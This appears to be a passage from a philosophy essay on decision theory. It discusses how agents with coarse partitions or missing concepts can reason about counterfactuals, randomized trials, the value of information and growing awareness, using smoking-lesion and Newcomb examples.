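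Omar can make the same calculation if he regards himself as a typical member of the population. Half of people smoke and 74 per cent of them get cancer, so at least 37 per cent of people would get cancer if they smoked. Anywhere from none to all of the half who don't smoke might get cancer if they did, so the upper limit is 87 per cent. By the same reasoning, between 13 and 63 per cent would get cancer if they abstained. Smoking could therefore be better than abstaining by as much as 36 or worse by as much as 64. So Omar can see that his figures don't settle whether he should smoke, even though he has never thought of a lesion.

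This method covers hidden causes of the outcomes an agent has listed, but not outcomes she hasn't thought of. If the button also sets off an alarm she hasn't considered, her range for the value of pressing may be wrong.

She can learn more from an experiment. In the lamp example with the faint hum, the lamp lights 90 per cent of the time when she feels like pressing the button. If she lets a coin decide instead, it lights about 70 per cent of the time. The gap is evidence that something she hasn't distinguished affects both her inclination to press and the lamp. She doesn't need to know what it is to use the new figure, 0.7, as the weight she was looking for.

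A randomized trial does the same for smoking. In the lesion example, about half of each group in the trial would get cancer. Omar could then keep "cancer" and "no cancer" as his only states and still reach the causal theorist's recommendation. He would also need to be sure that the trial tested the act he is considering and not a different act with the same name, as the cholesterol example showed.

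Many decisions come only once and can't be randomized, such as whether a government bans a party, so people have to rely on imagination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Timothy Williamson's view that we learn a counterfactual by imagining that its antecedent is true and robustly arriving at its consequent, with experience constraining what we imagine. If someone varies the background details and always imagines the same result, she has some reason to think that her cell isn't mixed. But she can vary only the details she has concepts for, so imagination helps least when her concepts are the problem.

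Checking partitions one decision at a time raises the problem of consistency again. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga counts a theory as having a single way of supposing acts only if its partitions for different decisions always give the same probabilities. McNamara's contextual theory allows these probabilities to vary somewhat. For everyday choices, the variation may do little harm, since each adequate partition gives the same ranking of the acts as a single fine description would. Bets on deterministic laws are harder, because philosophers disagree about which fine description to use, so the agent has no agreed ranking to compare with her own.

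### New evidence and new distinctions

People can sometimes improve a coarse partition using what they already know. Hoek describes an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick in which one group of students in Arizona estimated the number of murders a year in Detroit and another estimated the number in Michigan. The median answers were 200 for Detroit and 100 for Michigan. A student who remembers that Detroit is in Michigan can raise her estimate for the state without any new evidence or concepts.

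Some agents can't draw a distinction because they lack a concept it requires. Kipper and colleagues report an example that Teague takes from Stalnaker. William III, king of England in the 1690s, could have believed that England could avoid all war without believing that it could avoid nuclear war. A theorist can describe William's beliefs using a partition that separates nuclear wars from other wars, but William couldn't have drawn that distinction himself, however long he thought about it.

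The standard way to measure the value of information doesn't apply to someone in his position. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) explains how to measure the value of learning which cell is true in a partition the agent already has. For each cell, we find the value of her best act after learning that the cell is true. We average these values, weighted by her credences in the cells, and subtract the value of the best act available to her now. In the paper's example, the agent expects that her best act after learning would be worth 3 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. The average is 7/3, and her best act without the information is worth 1, so the information is worth 4/3.

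Suppose Nora could learn from a trial which of the two explanations is right. She would smoke if it supported the lesion explanation and abstain otherwise. Her expected value with the trial is 0.9 × (−40) + 0.1 × (−26) = −38.6. Without it, her best option is worth −42.4, so the trial is worth 3.8 to her.

Omar is already certain of one explanation, so he expects to learn nothing from the trial and values it at 0. But his plan to abstain is worth −47.6 by Nora's credences. If he adopted her distinction and her credences, he would smoke instead, which is worth 5.2 more by those credences even before anyone runs a trial. The trial would then add another 3.8. The standard calculation counts only the 3.8 from the evidence and omits the 5.2 from adopting the new distinction and its credences.

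According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Nielsen showed in 2024 that only CDT respects the value of information. If "information" has its standard meaning, the result covers new evidence but not new distinctions. It could then support using CDT to decide whether a trial is worthwhile, but it wouldn't give Omar a reason to look for concepts he lacks.

The value of new evidence may also depend on which states are used to calculate it. A theorem by the statistician I. J. Good implies that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can look inside the opaque box before choosing and is nearly certain that it is full. By the reasoning in the usual proof of the theorem, looking is worth almost $1,001,000, which the post rejects as clearly wrong. Skyrms argued that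 the proof works if the states are causal dependency hypotheses, but the post questions this too. If Skyrms is right, an agent whose own partition is too coarse to contain those hypotheses can't rely on the proof.

Philosophers who study "growing awareness" ask how an agent's credences should change when she acquires a new distinction. Richard Bradley has defended a rule on which the ratios between her old credences stay the same. If she thought rain twice as likely as snow before she heard of lesions, the rule says she should still think so afterwards. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, and separately Anna Mahtani, have argued that rationality doesn't always require this.

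Omar's counterfactuals are a difficult case for the rule. Suppose he hears of the lesion and comes to share Nora's credences. His credences about who smokes and who gets cancer can stay the same, but his credence that he would get cancer if he smoked falls from 0.74 to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.74, or about 0.52. The ratio of this credence to his credence that he wouldn't changes a lot, although he seems to have responded sensibly. The rule forbids this response if it covers counterfactuals. If it covers only facts, it permits the response but doesn't specify what his new weights should be.

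Omar can give some credence, say 0.2, to the cell "something I haven't thought of leads people both to smoke and to get cancer, and smoking itself is harmless" before he has any new concept. In that cell, smoking is better than abstaining by 10. With a credence of only 0.2, he should still abstain, but a trial that could reveal whether the cell is true is now worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to him instead of nothing.
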